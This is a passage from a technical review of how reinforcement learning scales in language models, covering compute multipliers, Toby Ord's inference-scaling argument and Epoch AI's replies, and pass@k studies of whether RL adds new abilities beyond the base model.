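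The factor of six applies at one score, and the fitted curves suggest that it grows with the target score. The comparisons here assume that both models score 25% before RL, and use whichever 8-billion set-up reaches each score with the least compute. Both models need about 6,000 GPU-hours to reach 55%. The smaller model needs about twice as much RL compute as Scout to reach 60%, and nearly six times as much to reach 63%. No amount of RL would take the smaller model above 64.5%, its highest fitted ceiling, whereas Scout's ceiling is 71%.

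Scout probably started from a higher score, which would make the factors larger. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, and Khatri and colleagues do not report how much pretraining compute either used. The comparison therefore shows how much RL compute a better base model saves, but not how much pretraining compute that model took.

### The compute multiplier that the law implies

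A forecaster who wants a multiplier needs the conversion in the other direction, from RL compute into pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues do not make it, and the derivation below is not theirs. It applies the definition of a compute multiplier to a simplified version of their law, in which both stages have log-linear returns:

S = s₀ + b·log₁₀ C_pre + g·log₁₀(C_RL/C₀)

S is the score and C_pre the pretraining compute. C₀ is a small baseline amount of RL compute, b is the number of points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and g is the number per tenfold increase in RL compute. Suppose that a model with only the baseline RL needs m times as much pretraining to reach the same score. Its extra pretraining has to earn what RL earned, so

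b·log₁₀ m = g·log₁₀(C_RL/C₀),

which gives

m = (C_RL/C₀)^(g/b).

The multiplier is proportional to C_RL^(g/b) and doesn't depend on C_pre. It changes with the RL budget, but at a fixed RL budget it is the same for every pretraining run.

The table uses b = 10 and g = 5, so m grows as the square root of RL compute. The chess fits give a g of about 5, but b is harder to estimate from them. The table starts from 100 units of pretraining and a baseline of 1 unit of RL.

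| RL compute | Points from RL | Pretraining needed to match | m | Total compute used | Saving on total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 316 | 3.2 | 110 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 3,162 | 32 | 1,100 | 2.9 |

In the third row, RL multiplies effective pretraining compute by 10, but that figure is specific to an RL budget of 100 units. With 1,000 units, the multiplier is 32.

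The last column accounts for RL's own compute by dividing the compute of the matching pretraining run by the total. The saving peaks when RL compute equals pretraining compute, then falls because more pretraining would have helped more than the additional RL. Counting RL compute also means that even a fixed amount of RL does not give an exactly constant factor. With 100 units of RL, the saving on total compute is 5 for a pretraining run of 100 units, 9.1 for 1,000 units and 9.9 for 10,000. It approaches ten as RL becomes a negligible share of the total.

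Developers may instead scale RL compute in proportion to pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in both then adds 15 points, compared with 10 from pretraining alone, so the curve is 50% steeper and m grows 3.2-fold. A forecaster who kept m at 10 would predict a gain of 10 points from the next tenfold increase, which is 5 too few.

In the joint law, the slope g is larger for models pretrained on more text, so the exponent g/b is larger too. Suppose g is 5 at 100 units of pretraining and, as in the chess fits, rises by about 1.7 points per tenfold increase. It is then 3.3 at 10 units and 6.7 at 1,000. With 100 units of RL, the multiplier m is about 4.6 after 10 units of pretraining, 10 after 100 and 22 after 1,000. The multiplier from a fixed RL budget therefore grows with pretraining, and measuring it on a small model would understate what RL does for a large one.

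Suppose RL stops helping once it has added 15 points. With g = 5, this happens at 1,000 units of RL, where m is 32, and m stays at 32 for any larger budget. Under the sigmoid law, the gains would shrink gradually instead of stopping suddenly, but m would still approach a limit. Once m levels off, RL looks like a one-time gain again, and only a better pretrained model or a change to the RL set-up can raise the score.

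A saturated RL stage is a true multiplier only if the ceiling rises with pretraining at the same rate as the score without RL. If each tenfold increase in pretraining raises the ceiling by 15 points and the score without RL by 10, the multiplier m keeps growing with the size of the pretraining run. The chess experiments give some evidence that ceilings depend on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter model's runs started to level off, and for that model Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings between 12% and 47% across ten amounts of pretraining. Ceilings were higher when loss was lower, and loss explained 90% of the variation in the ceilings.

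### How to divide a budget

In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues also found the split of compute between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1 for each model size and total budget. At small budgets, almost all the compute belonged in pretraining, because more RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model.

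They then used the joint law to score recipes they had not trained, trying about 400 ways of splitting each budget across 13 model sizes and 260 budgets. The best RL share rose from about 20%, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Many nearby splits score almost as well, so the exact percentages mean little, but the whole range of near-best RL shares rose as the budget grew.

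The simplified law helps explain the rise. One more unit of pretraining compute adds points in proportion to b/C_pre, and one more unit of RL compute adds points in proportion to g/C_RL. At the best split these gains are equal, since otherwise moving compute from one stage to the other would improve the result. This gives C_RL/C_pre = g/b, so the best RL share is g/(b + g). With b = 10 and g = 5, the share is a third at every budget. It grows only if g rises or b falls, and both happened in the chess experiments. More pretraining steepened the RL slope and brought the loss closer to its floor, where additional pretraining adds less.

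The same rule also gives the exchange rate implied by a best split. RL shares of 20% and 28% imply that g/b is about 0.25 and 0.39, so at those splits a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a 1.8-fold or 2.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's rough claim about GPT-5, that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, implies that g/b is at least 1. These estimates come from very different tasks. Epoch AI was also describing a developer that had so far used only a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, which is probably where the RL curve is steepest.

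*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models pretraining, SFT and RL, and also gives pretraining the largest share of compute, but in that model the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls. The difference from the chess result probably comes from saturation. The joint law makes RL gains log-linear in compute, so they cannot flatten as RL compute grows, while the analytical model includes an RL plateau. As RL nears a plateau, g falls, and so does g/(b + g). Shen and colleagues warn that their straight line is a local approximation and not evidence that RL gains are unlimited.

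The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on what the developer wants to improve. For pass@16, RL did little for the larger chess models and sometimes lowered the score slightly, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Adding a third stage may also help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that a middle stage between pretraining and RL made better use of the same compute. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data.

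Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide a fixed RL budget into generating attempts, updating the model and running any model that grades the attempts. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With the 3-billion model and rewards computed by rules, the best runs used about 72% of the budget for updates. When a separate model graded the reasoning steps, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the compute. The best division also changed with the model's size and the test. Their experiments cover one model family, with few repeats, and they adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. If the effect holds more widely, g depends on how well a developer divides the RL budget as well as on its size.

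### The four tests

RL acts as a constant compute multiplier across scales only if the RL budget stays fixed and small compared with pretraining, and g/b does not change as pretraining grows. The last condition fails in the chess fits, where g rises with tokens and b falls as the loss nears its floor.

The requirement that the factor be the same on every task fails more clearly. The exponent g/b is a ratio of two slopes, and both depend on the test. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger models had nearly reached their ceiling, so their g was close to zero, while on harder puzzles it was still several points per tenfold increase. The multiplier stays near 1 when g/b is small and grows quickly with the RL budget when g/b is large. Differences in g/b between tests would produce the kind of spread across benchmarks that Ho and Berg found.

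The returns to further compute also differ from the old ones if the developer scales RL along with pretraining. In the worked case, each tenfold increase in both adds 15 points instead of 10.

The remaining condition is that the old method could reach the new score with a finite amount of compute. In the simplified law it always can, because the pretraining line continues indefinitely. Under the chess fits, which include a loss floor, it sometimes cannot. Shen and colleagues fitted the score before RL on medium-difficulty puzzles as 14.62·10^(−4.30L), where L is the pretraining loss. Their pretraining law puts the lowest possible loss at 0.412. At that loss, their formulas give a score of about 25% before RL and about 68% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. If both fits held that far, pretraining alone could not take a model past about 25%, and any higher score would have no pretraining equivalent.

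Both numbers are extrapolated well beyond the data, and the baseline is weaker than it could be. During SFT, the models learned to write out candidate lines, which gave a lower pass@1 before RL than training on the correct moves alone. A developer who didn't plan to use RL would train on the correct moves alone, which would raise the 25% by an unknown amount.

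## How much of the gain comes from longer answers

The joint law includes pretraining compute and RL compute but not answer length. A reasoning model writes much longer answers than the model it was trained from, so it uses more inference compute, the compute needed to produce answers, each time someone runs it. Comparing the two models therefore changes both training and inference compute. Toby Ord argues that most of the improvement comes from the longer answers and that RL compute itself adds little for the amount used.

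### Claude at equal token budgets

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) separates the two effects by comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from. Like Ho and Berg, whose data he reused, Ord paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data include scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several answer lengths because it runs with different thinking budgets. He drew a straight line through those scores on a logarithmic token axis and measured how far the base model fell below the line at its own, shorter length. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and he credited the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

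| Benchmark | Gain from RL at the base model's length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH Level 5 used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's, and those on GPQA Diamond more than ten times as many.

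Ho and Berg had reached a more even split from the same models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, their Epoch AI analysis behind the ninefold estimate for o1, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain with and without extended thinking. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would be a factor of about 3 from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so Ho and Berg credited training with some of the gain from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. Ho and Berg also measure gains as factors of pretraining compute, while Ord measures them in points.

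Ord acknowledges that the straight line exaggerates the result on the mock AIME. Scores can't fall below zero, so the true curve has to bend near the bottom, but he reports that the gain from RL stays much smaller than the gain from longer answers with any S-curve he fits. The pairing of the models is also a guess. If Anthropic improved the base model before applying RL, some of the 4 to 9 points came from that improvement, which would make RL's share even smaller.

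The order of the accounting is a bigger problem. Ord measures what RL adds to short answers and then what length adds to the trained model, but not what the base model would gain from writing 30 times as much. If the base model gained nothing from the extra length on MATH Level 5, RL would account for all 34 points of the gain at that length. If it gained 10 points, for example by voting over many short answers, RL would account for 24. RL's share of the gain is 18% in Ord's order and could be as high as 100% in the reverse order. Ord says that RL taught the model to use long chains of thought productively, so he would probably accept that RL and length work together. But a forecaster can't use his percentages to work out how much of the gain would remain without RL.

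### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

The Claude comparison covers only the step from no reasoning training to some. To estimate what further RL adds, Ord used OpenAI's charts, first in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) and then in a longer paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025).

OpenAI's announcement of o1 plotted AIME accuracy in two panels, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but Ord confirmed the range from a later version of the chart that labels relative compute. More RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. More inference raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord rounds the ratio of the slopes to one half, which means RL compute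 must grow by twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% therefore takes a hundredfold increase in inference compute or a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

The rounding matters because the slope is in an exponent. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the same 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much compute. The o3 launch chart is closer to Ord's number. Accuracy there, on another version of the AIME, rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much compute.

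Ord also compared successive models at different answer lengths. If a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points and a tenfold increase in inference adds 30, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 should improve scores as much as using about 3.2 times as many tokens. o3 matched o1's scores at about a third of the cost. Ord takes this to mean a third of the tokens, which holds only if a token cost the same to produce on both models. A similar gap separates o3 from GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Ord notes that this gap fits another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the gap is consistent with his rule without testing it.

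The rule that 10,000 times more RL equals 100 times more inference assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the range in the charts and that results on the AIME carry over to other tasks. Ord checked the inference slope on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and found similar slopes, though he says some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a worse slope. He had no RL curves from companies other than OpenAI, but he argues that their RL probably doesn't scale much better because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. That is weak evidence, since a rival could reach the same score with a better base model or a different amount of RL.

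He also has to assume that the answers on the RL panel stayed about the same length during training, but OpenAI did not publish their length. If o1's answers got longer as it trained, some of the 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute came from extra inference compute, and RL alone contributed less.

### The conversion into pretraining

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used 100 times more pretraining compute. To estimate how much more inference compute would match one step, Ord relies on two earlier estimates, one by Jones (2021) from board games and one by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) for Epoch AI. Both suggest roughly 1,000 times more. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching one step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord thinks this poor return fits how little information RL gets from each FLOP, but a constant disadvantage would move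 the line sideways without changing its slope.

In the formula for the implied multiplier, m = (C_RL/C₀)^(g/b), the exponent g/b is one third, because a millionfold increase in RL compute gives an m of 100. The table applies Ord's rates to a developer whose RL compute already equals its pretraining compute. The last column assumes that pretraining stays fixed.

| Increase in RL compute | Equivalent increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
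|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 22 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500,000 |

The first row shows why Ord thinks the period of scaling RL with little extra compute is ending. With 5.5 times the training compute, the developer gets the same gain as from 2.2 times the pretraining. The same total compute would have been enough for ten times the pretraining. For the last row, Ord calculates that a millionfold increase for Grok 4 would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's cluster with five data centres the size of the whole cluster and using five years of the world's electricity. He multiplies the total by a million, whereas the table gives half that, but the conclusion is the same.

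Ord estimated in late 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. By his exponent, that growth in RL compute gave the same gain as 100 times more pretraining compute.

If the exponent is one third, the best split from the previous section would give RL a quarter of training compute and pretraining the rest. A developer that split compute equally between the two would have used too much on RL for any skill that both stages can teach. This doesn't apply where pretraining can't teach the skill or where suitable text has run out.

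The exponent of one third falls between the 0.25 and 0.39 implied by the best splits in the chess experiments. The agreement may be a coincidence, since chess puzzles and the AIME have little in common. The million-fold figure is far less certain than the exponent, because a modest error in a slope read from a chart can change it by a factor of a thousand. To match 100 times more pretraining, RL compute would have to grow about 130,000-fold at an exponent of 0.39 and 100 million-fold at 0.25. If the RL slope were twice as steep, the exponent would be two thirds and a thousandfold increase would be enough.

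Training compute also leaves out much of the difference between the two routes. Under the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with nine times the pretraining compute would have about three times as many parameters, so it would need about three times as much compute to generate each token. A reasoning model that writes 30 times as many tokens needs 30 times as much compute per answer. A pretraining equivalent of 9 doesn't include this tenfold difference.

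### What longer answers can't replace

Critics of Ord's conversion rates have pointed out that inference compute stops helping at some point and that RL moves that point. One critic gave the example of Grok 4, which probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than some earlier version of the same model. If 10,000 times more RL equals 100 times more inference, the earlier version should match Grok 4 when it thinks for 100 times as long, and the critic doubted that it would. Ord replied that RL does allow longer chains of thought and that most of its benefit comes this way, so developers pay for RL once but for the longer answers every time. The two mostly agree, but Ord concedes in his reply that the conversion works only within the range of lengths that a model can already use.

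Epoch AI reached a similar position in its February 2026 response. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. It thinks Ord may understate the return to inference, because his charts mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods like sampling many answers and keeping the best. It also says RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, usually because the trained model can sustain a longer output.

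Ord says he looked into the question partly because two people had disagreed with him. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had said that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You had said that the growth in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. Ord believes his evidence answers both objections.

The evidence against Hendrycks is mixed. At equal length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 4 to 9 points. But if o3 needed a third of o1's tokens for the same score, and scores rise 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, then o3 scored about 15 points higher than o1 with the same number of tokens. Some of that large gain may come from a better base model. Ord notes that comparisons between released models include every other improvement and so inflate the apparent gain from RL. The Claude comparison can't test You's claim,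 which is about what happens after the first jump in length.

Ord's conclusion that longer answers are the main remaining route to progress depends on the claim that pretraining had stalled, which other critics questioned. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on his *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Sharmake argued that a smaller improvement was to be expected from GPT-4.5 because it used only about 15 times GPT-4's compute, far short of the hundredfold steps between earlier generations. Another commenter, Peter, noted that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. Ord replied that the step seemed to amount to climbing about half of one benchmark, which was slower progress than he had expected. He also warned that such comparisons are hard because older tests saturate and new ones replace them. Peter also pointed out that xAI's chart of Grok 4's RL compute has no numbers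 on it.

Token counts can also rise because the tasks are bigger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring cost as a share of what a person would charge. Suppose an AI system costs $1 to run on a job that would take $50 of human time, and a newer system costs $10 to run on a $500 job. The cost per job is ten times higher, but it is still 2% of the human cost. Redwood Research reserves "inference scaling" for improvements that come from raising that share, for example by spending $10 on the $50 job. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data.

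This objection doesn't affect the AIME slopes, because the problems on that exam stay the same size. It matters more for measures such as METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A commenter under the Redwood post suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the horizon. If the two double at the same rate, longer outputs reflect longer tasks. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if rising inference spending explained part of the growth in METR's results.

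### Whether long answers stay expensive

Ord argues that a developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every query. He says AI companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer matters a great deal, and more users increase the total cost.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, by its very rough estimate five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Developers lower the cost by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, making each token cheaper with better software and chips, and teaching models to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude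 Sonnet 4.

The clearest test at a fixed score comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall fivefold in a full year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

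The FrontierMath result supports Epoch AI on cost but doesn't settle the return to RL. By Ord's rule, an 8.6-fold saving in tokens would require about 74 times as much RL compute. Josh You described RL compute growing tenfold every four months for the early reasoning models. At that rate, it would have grown a hundredfold over those eight months, so Ord's rule could account for the whole saving. A larger base model could also account for it, since GPT-5.2's higher price suggests that it is bigger than o4-mini. A better RL recipe or better training problems might have helped too. OpenAI has not published enough to separate these explanations.

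At Epoch AI's rates, a thirtyfold cost penalty would disappear in 18 months to two years. For a forecaster, Ord's permanent burden then becomes a delay between the first demonstration of a capability and its cheap use. The newest capabilities can still get more expensive in the meantime. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in *The Price of Progress*, which compiled current and historical prices for running benchmarks. The price of a given score fell very fast on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering tests, but much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that if demand for compute outgrows supply, customers who need the best models will pay more, while everyone else shifts to smaller models that soon catch up with today's best.

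Epoch AI gives several reasons why the fall in costs could slow. Very small models may never handle long, open-ended work. Models trained on another model's reasoning tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the real fall in costs may be smaller than the measured one.

Better methods should also raise the return to RL. Epoch AI expects the RL slope has improved since o1 and o3, mainly through better and more varied training tasks, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of the budget. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3 a year and hardware progress by 1.4. Together they would increase it tenfold every 1.6 years, even if spending stopped growing. At Ord's slope, a tenfold increase in effective RL compute would add about 15 points in the middle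 range of a test like the AIME. Gaining 15 points every 1.6 years is about a fifth of the pace when RL compute was growing tenfold every four months.

Ord's forecast has become less pessimistic. In his October essay, he allowed for one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a tenfold increase in RL, and in his November paper, for another jump or two from ten or a hundred times more. In his 2026 thread, he expects about ten times more before RL matches pretraining, and perhaps ten times more after that, since GPT-4.5 showed that developers could afford a training run ten times larger. At his slope, a hundredfold increase would add about 30 points. He predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

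### A separate RL curve for each answer length

Ord's two slopes can be combined in one formula, with T for the number of tokens per answer:

S = s₀ + g·log₁₀ C_RL + h·log₁₀ T

On the AIME, g is about 15 and h about 30. The formula holds only up to the longest answer the model can use well, and more RL raises that limit. The measured slope from adding RL is g if T is fixed, but it also includes the contribution of the extra tokens if answers lengthen during training.

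The difference can be large. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, ten times as many training steps took 20 to 30 times the GPU-hours because the attempts grew longer. If GPU-hours per step rose in proportion to the length of the attempts, the attempts roughly doubled in length for every tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Doubling the length adds 9 points at h = 30. If Ord's 15 points per tenfold of RL hold at a fixed length, the gain with growing answers is 24 points per tenfold. If his 15 points already include the effect of growing answers, only 6 come from RL at a fixed length. The comparison between o1 and o3 supports the first reading, because it holds cost roughly equal, but other improvements may have helped o3.

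Ord's conversion rates imply a pretraining slope b of 45 points per tenfold increase in compute, since 1,000 times more inference is worth 90 points and equals 100 times more pretraining. (This describes the slope and not an actual score, because no test has a 90-point range between its floor and its ceiling.) If answers grow longer, the exponent g/b rises from a third to about 0.53. Matching 100 times more pretraining would then take about 6,000 times more RL, with answers 13 times longer, compared with a million times more RL if answers stayed the same length. Both figures rest on a few points from OpenAI's charts, so neither deserves much confidence. But they describe the same model and training, and they differ by a factor of more than 150 because of an assumption about answer length that forecasts often leave unstated.

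The ceiling of an RL curve also depends on answer length, since Khatri and colleagues raised theirs by allowing longer attempts. Scores still rise with RL compute at a fixed length, so longer answers don't explain all of the gain. But a forecast of RL's returns has to specify how many tokens the model may use per answer, and a slope measured from the best scores of successive models will overstate what RL adds at a fixed length.

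## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, and what limits it

Longer answers and repeated attempts raise a score only if the model can find a correct solution at all. RL may just make correct solutions more frequent. Its returns would then stop at a ceiling that depends on pretraining, and raising that ceiling would require a better base model. But if RL can give a model abilities that pretraining did not, perhaps no amount of pretraining would match it, and RL would have no finite compute multiplier. To find out, researchers give a model hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after RL and compare pass@k.

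### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

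RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and RL raises the success rate on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%, because 256 attempts were usually enough to solve either problem before RL and are now usually enough for only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

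With many attempts, a model may also reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests. They also found that the base model gave the RL model's solutions a high probability, which suggests it could have written them, but they checked only two AIME problems.

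They conclude that the base model bounds what its RL version can do, but the models they trained were still far from that bound. With each of the six RL algorithms they used, the RL model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So scaling up RL could keep improving a model for a long time, even if it only brings out abilities the base model already has. They left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model past its base.

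A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so the bound doesn't come from the size of the network.

### Rare successes decide the comparison

A language model gives some probability to every text, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. A problem is therefore out of a model's reach only for a given number of attempts. Pass@k at a large k depends heavily on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts, so small changes in its success rate on them can change the score a lot.

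In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported, contrary to Yue, that prolonged RL training let a model solve a wider range of problems. Cheng and colleagues, who compared the sigmoid and log-linear laws, then found both effects in the same models. They gave Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B the same 200 steps of RL on mathematics, and sampled 1,024 answers per question from each model before and after.

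| Model and test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets. Neither model trained on it. These runs were short, so widening a model's range does not require prolonged training, at least on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds.

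The rises in the table are better supported than the falls. On AIME 2024, Qwen solved 27 of the 30 questions before RL and 25 after. Before RL, it had answered one of the two lost questions correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for that change, so it could easily be chance. On BoxNet, Gemma gained 14 puzzles and lost none, which by the same test would happen by chance about once in 8,000 trials. On one puzzle, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

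Some drops also reflect the format of the test. Qwen's pass@16 on GPQA Diamond fell from 91% to 84%, but the questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. An RL model that settles on one answer and repeats it will score lower on this measure even if it has lost no knowledge.

RL can still remove an ability. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, its pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. But the RL model never solved one problem that the base model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, because every program it wrote ran out of time. Across all 377 problems, the RL model failed to solve 22 that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not.

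The shift between strategies that Cheng and colleagues describe can explain both directions. If RL raises a strategy's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1 on that problem rises by about one percentage point, while pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The model appears to have learned something new, although it only uses an old strategy more often.

About one in eight RL responses used a strategy that the base model's responses did not, but this is weak evidence that RL added anything new. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search. But if the base model used binary search 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of its 16 responses used it.

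### What RL does to single chess moves

Chess allows a closer look because each position has a limited set of legal moves and a program can identify the right one. Before RL and at several points during it, Shen and colleagues estimated how likely their models were to play each legal move, averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces per puzzle.

RL made the models' preferences sharper on average. If that were its only effect, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to some power and rescaled to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, for instance, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to 78%, 20% and 2%. This rule fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely from one position to the next.

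On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. As the puzzles got harder, two other changes became more common. In some positions, RL raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three and the most probable wrong move became more likely. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why RL raised pass@1 without reliably raising pass@16.

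The paper describes the moves that rose as nearly absent before RL, but 5% is a generous threshold for that. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will play it at least once in 16 tries about half the time. These moves were rare, but repeated sampling could readily find them, so the result is consistent with RL amplifying what the model can already do.

RL also changed the reasoning traces. In the runs that Shen and colleagues examined, models of 20 and 50 million parameters learned to consider more candidate moves and choose better among them. They did not look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

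### When no attempt succeeds

RL learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, so it can't start on a problem that the model never solves. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds.

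Qu taught three small models the two operations separately until they performed each almost perfectly. None of them solved any mixed test problems in 64 attempts. After identical RL, two of the three still solved none. Qu then showed versions of the models 100 worked examples of mixed sequences before RL. One of the two that had failed, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6% of the problems in one attempt after seeing the examples. RL raised this to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. Having the component skills was not enough for RL to work on this model, and a few early successes made a large difference.

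The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 48% with RL alone. Qu found that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or about one success in 20,000 attempts. This suggests that RL amplified a solution the model could already find, although a researcher who looked only at the test problems would conclude that RL had created the ability.

The length of the returns curve's slow start depends on how often the base model succeeds before RL. In a run like DeepSeek's, with 512 attempts per step, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would produce about five successes per step, while one that succeeds once in 20,000 would produce about one every 40 steps. The slow start would last far longer for the second model, and more pretraining could shorten it.

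Qu distinguishes three cases. If the model already finds solutions, RL amplifies them. If it has the component skills but can't combine them, RL may need help. If it lacks the skills, it needs more training data before RL. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, though the experiments used only small models and artificial tasks. Qu also concedes that measuring the component skills has not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of full solutions doesn't.

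Developers can help a model solve some problems it would otherwise fail, which gives RL successes to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a stronger teacher model guides the model on a small number of problems slightly too hard for it to solve alone. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did. The new ability then comes partly from the teacher, as in distillation.

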